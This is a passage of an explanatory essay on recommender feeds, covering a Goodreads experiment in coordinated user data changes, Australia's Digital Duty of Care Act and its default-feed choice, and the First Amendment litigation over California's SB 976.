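The researchers also tested the idea on data from Goodreads, a website where people record and rate books. They trained a small language model to recommend young-adult books, then retrained it after changing the records of 80% of the readers who mainly liked the 30 most popular books. To each of these records, they added one of ten niche books and one, three or seven older books by the same authors. Recommendations for readers who liked niche books improved significantly, and overall accuracy hardly changed. However, the researchers only simulated this participation, and recruiting 80% of mainstream readers seems unrealistic.

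Such a movement looks very much like an engagement pod in the interaction log, and a brand could use the same method to promote a bad book. Fedorova and colleagues suggest using their model to study bots and coordinated negative reviews. A platform that removed every coordinated group would also remove those that improve its recommendations.

### Australia's choice of default feed

Some governments now want people to be able to avoid personalised ranking. In September 2026, Australia's government published a draft law on this. Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, described it as a switch to chronological defaults. The official announcement, the Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way* (2026), describes a milder rule. Platforms must notify new and existing users and let them choose as their default either a feed that includes personalised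 recommendations or one that shows the friends and creators they follow.

Parliament passed the law, the Digital Duty of Care Act, on 25 November (Smalley, 2026, *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*). It has not yet changed anyone's feed. GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) reports a 12-month transition for the wider duty, and the government is still consulting on which services must offer the choice and how the controls will work.

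Much will depend on those rules because, as GeekRadar points out, the followed-accounts option determines whose posts appear but not their order. A platform could rank those posts by predicted replies, which would keep an argumentative cousin's posts at the top. The September draft, the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), defines a recommender very broadly, covering any service that can select material using information associated with a user's account. Read literally, this includes a plain list of posts from followed accounts, since the list of accounts a user follows is such information. The draft therefore relies on the minister to specify which "user empowerment tools" a service must provide.

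Campaigners had asked for stricter rules, with feeds chronological unless the user opted in to personalisation, and any "discover" feed showing what was broadly popular. The Greens also supported an opt-in rule (Macquarie University, *Australia could switch off social media algorithms under new law*), and most experts thought it would have been the better approach (Pearlman, 2026, *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out*). The low use of ranking controls supports the case for opting in, because an opt-out that depends on people finding a setting would change little. A notification that makes everyone choose should work better, though a platform could still design it to favour one answer.

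The campaigners' plan for discovery has a weakness, because a feed of broadly popular posts still ranks by engagement, but without personalization. Bought likes might work even better there than on X, where the score depends mainly on predictions of what each viewer will do.

Accounts can game a strictly chronological feed more simply, by posting more often. If someone follows 100 accounts that each post once a day, and one of them starts posting 20 times a day, that account will supply 20 of 119 daily posts, or 17% of the feed. Brands that now compete for replies would have a reason to post more.

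Platforms object that people say they prefer feeds without algorithms but then use those feeds less. Hutchinson replies that less scrolling may be good for users even if it is bad for business. The experiments with chronological feeds could not show whether people who scrolled less had lost something they valued, though participants on Meta's platforms saw more content from untrustworthy sources. Given this uncertainty, letting people choose whether to get recommendations is better than banning them, because people who find them useful can keep them.

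In the Liberal Party of Australia's *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form*, the opposition said that the draft gave the communications minister too much power and lacked safeguards for lawful speech and journalism. This objection is stronger against the rest of the law, which requires platforms to reduce harmful material, than against the choice of feed, which removes no posts. But the minister's power to specify tools is broad enough that a future minister could demand something more intrusive than a menu with two options.

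The bill passed the Senate after the government agreed to let individuals sue platforms, according to Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026). The maximum fine is A$109.2 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. For Meta, 5% would be about US$13 billion if its turnover stayed at the third-quarter 2026 rate for a year. A court would decide the actual amount, but a platform would find a fine near the maximum far harder to ignore than users scrolling somewhat less.

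### California's SB 976

California's law is stricter but applies only to minors. SB 976, signed in 2024, prohibits platforms from showing personalised feeds to anyone under 18 without a parent's consent. New York passed a similar law the same year. According to Masnick's highly critical commentary, *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), the California law also limits children to an hour a day of these "addictive feeds" by default.

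Meta, Google and TikTok asked a federal court to block the law, arguing that it violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Judge Edward Davila refused in August 2026, according to Stanciuc's *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (2026). The decision was preliminary, so the companies could still win at trial. Law360's *Google, Meta, Tiktok Still Subject To Calif. Feed Algorithm Law* describes it as a finding that they had failed to show an infringement.

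The dispute is over whether ranking a feed is a form of expression. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated content moderation as editorial judgment, which the First Amendment protects, but did not decide whether that protection covers feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. Davila decided that the companies had not shown that their feeds were expressive. Each company said that its feed conveyed a message along the lines of "you will find this interesting". The judge answered that the companies leave it to a predictive model to decide what users will find interesting, which makes the feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests".

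Masnick objects that a prediction about what someone will enjoy is still an opinion, and that publishers and bookshops constantly make such judgments about their customers. The way recommenders work supports him. A model may estimate the chance of a reply, but people at the platform decide how much a reply counts, so the ranking reflects their judgment as well as users' behavior.

The law may still be justified. Courts sometimes allow rules that restrict expression if the government has a strong enough reason, and California says it has one. In its brief to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, the state argued that personalised feeds are "habit-forming, addictive, and cause an array of harms to children", according to MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026). Masnick disputes the science. The feed experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X cannot settle the question,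 because their participants were adults. The law also burdens adults, since a site can't tell which users are children without checking ages, and Masnick fears the checks will invade privacy.

The companies have appealed, and in September they urged the Ninth Circuit to block enforcement, as MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026) reports. A group of law professors, including the dean of Berkeley's law school, supported them, arguing that the First Amendment protects decisions about how messages fit together in a compilation, according to MediaPost's *Watchdogs, Experts* (2026). The appeal was still pending when California filed its reply brief on 6 October.

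Winning on this argument could expose the companies to liability in other cases. US law generally shields platforms from liability for what their users post, but not for their own speech. In 2024, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia held in *Anderson v. TikTok* that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own speech. The court allowed a mother to sue over a dangerous challenge that the app had recommended to her ten-year-old daughter, who died attempting it.
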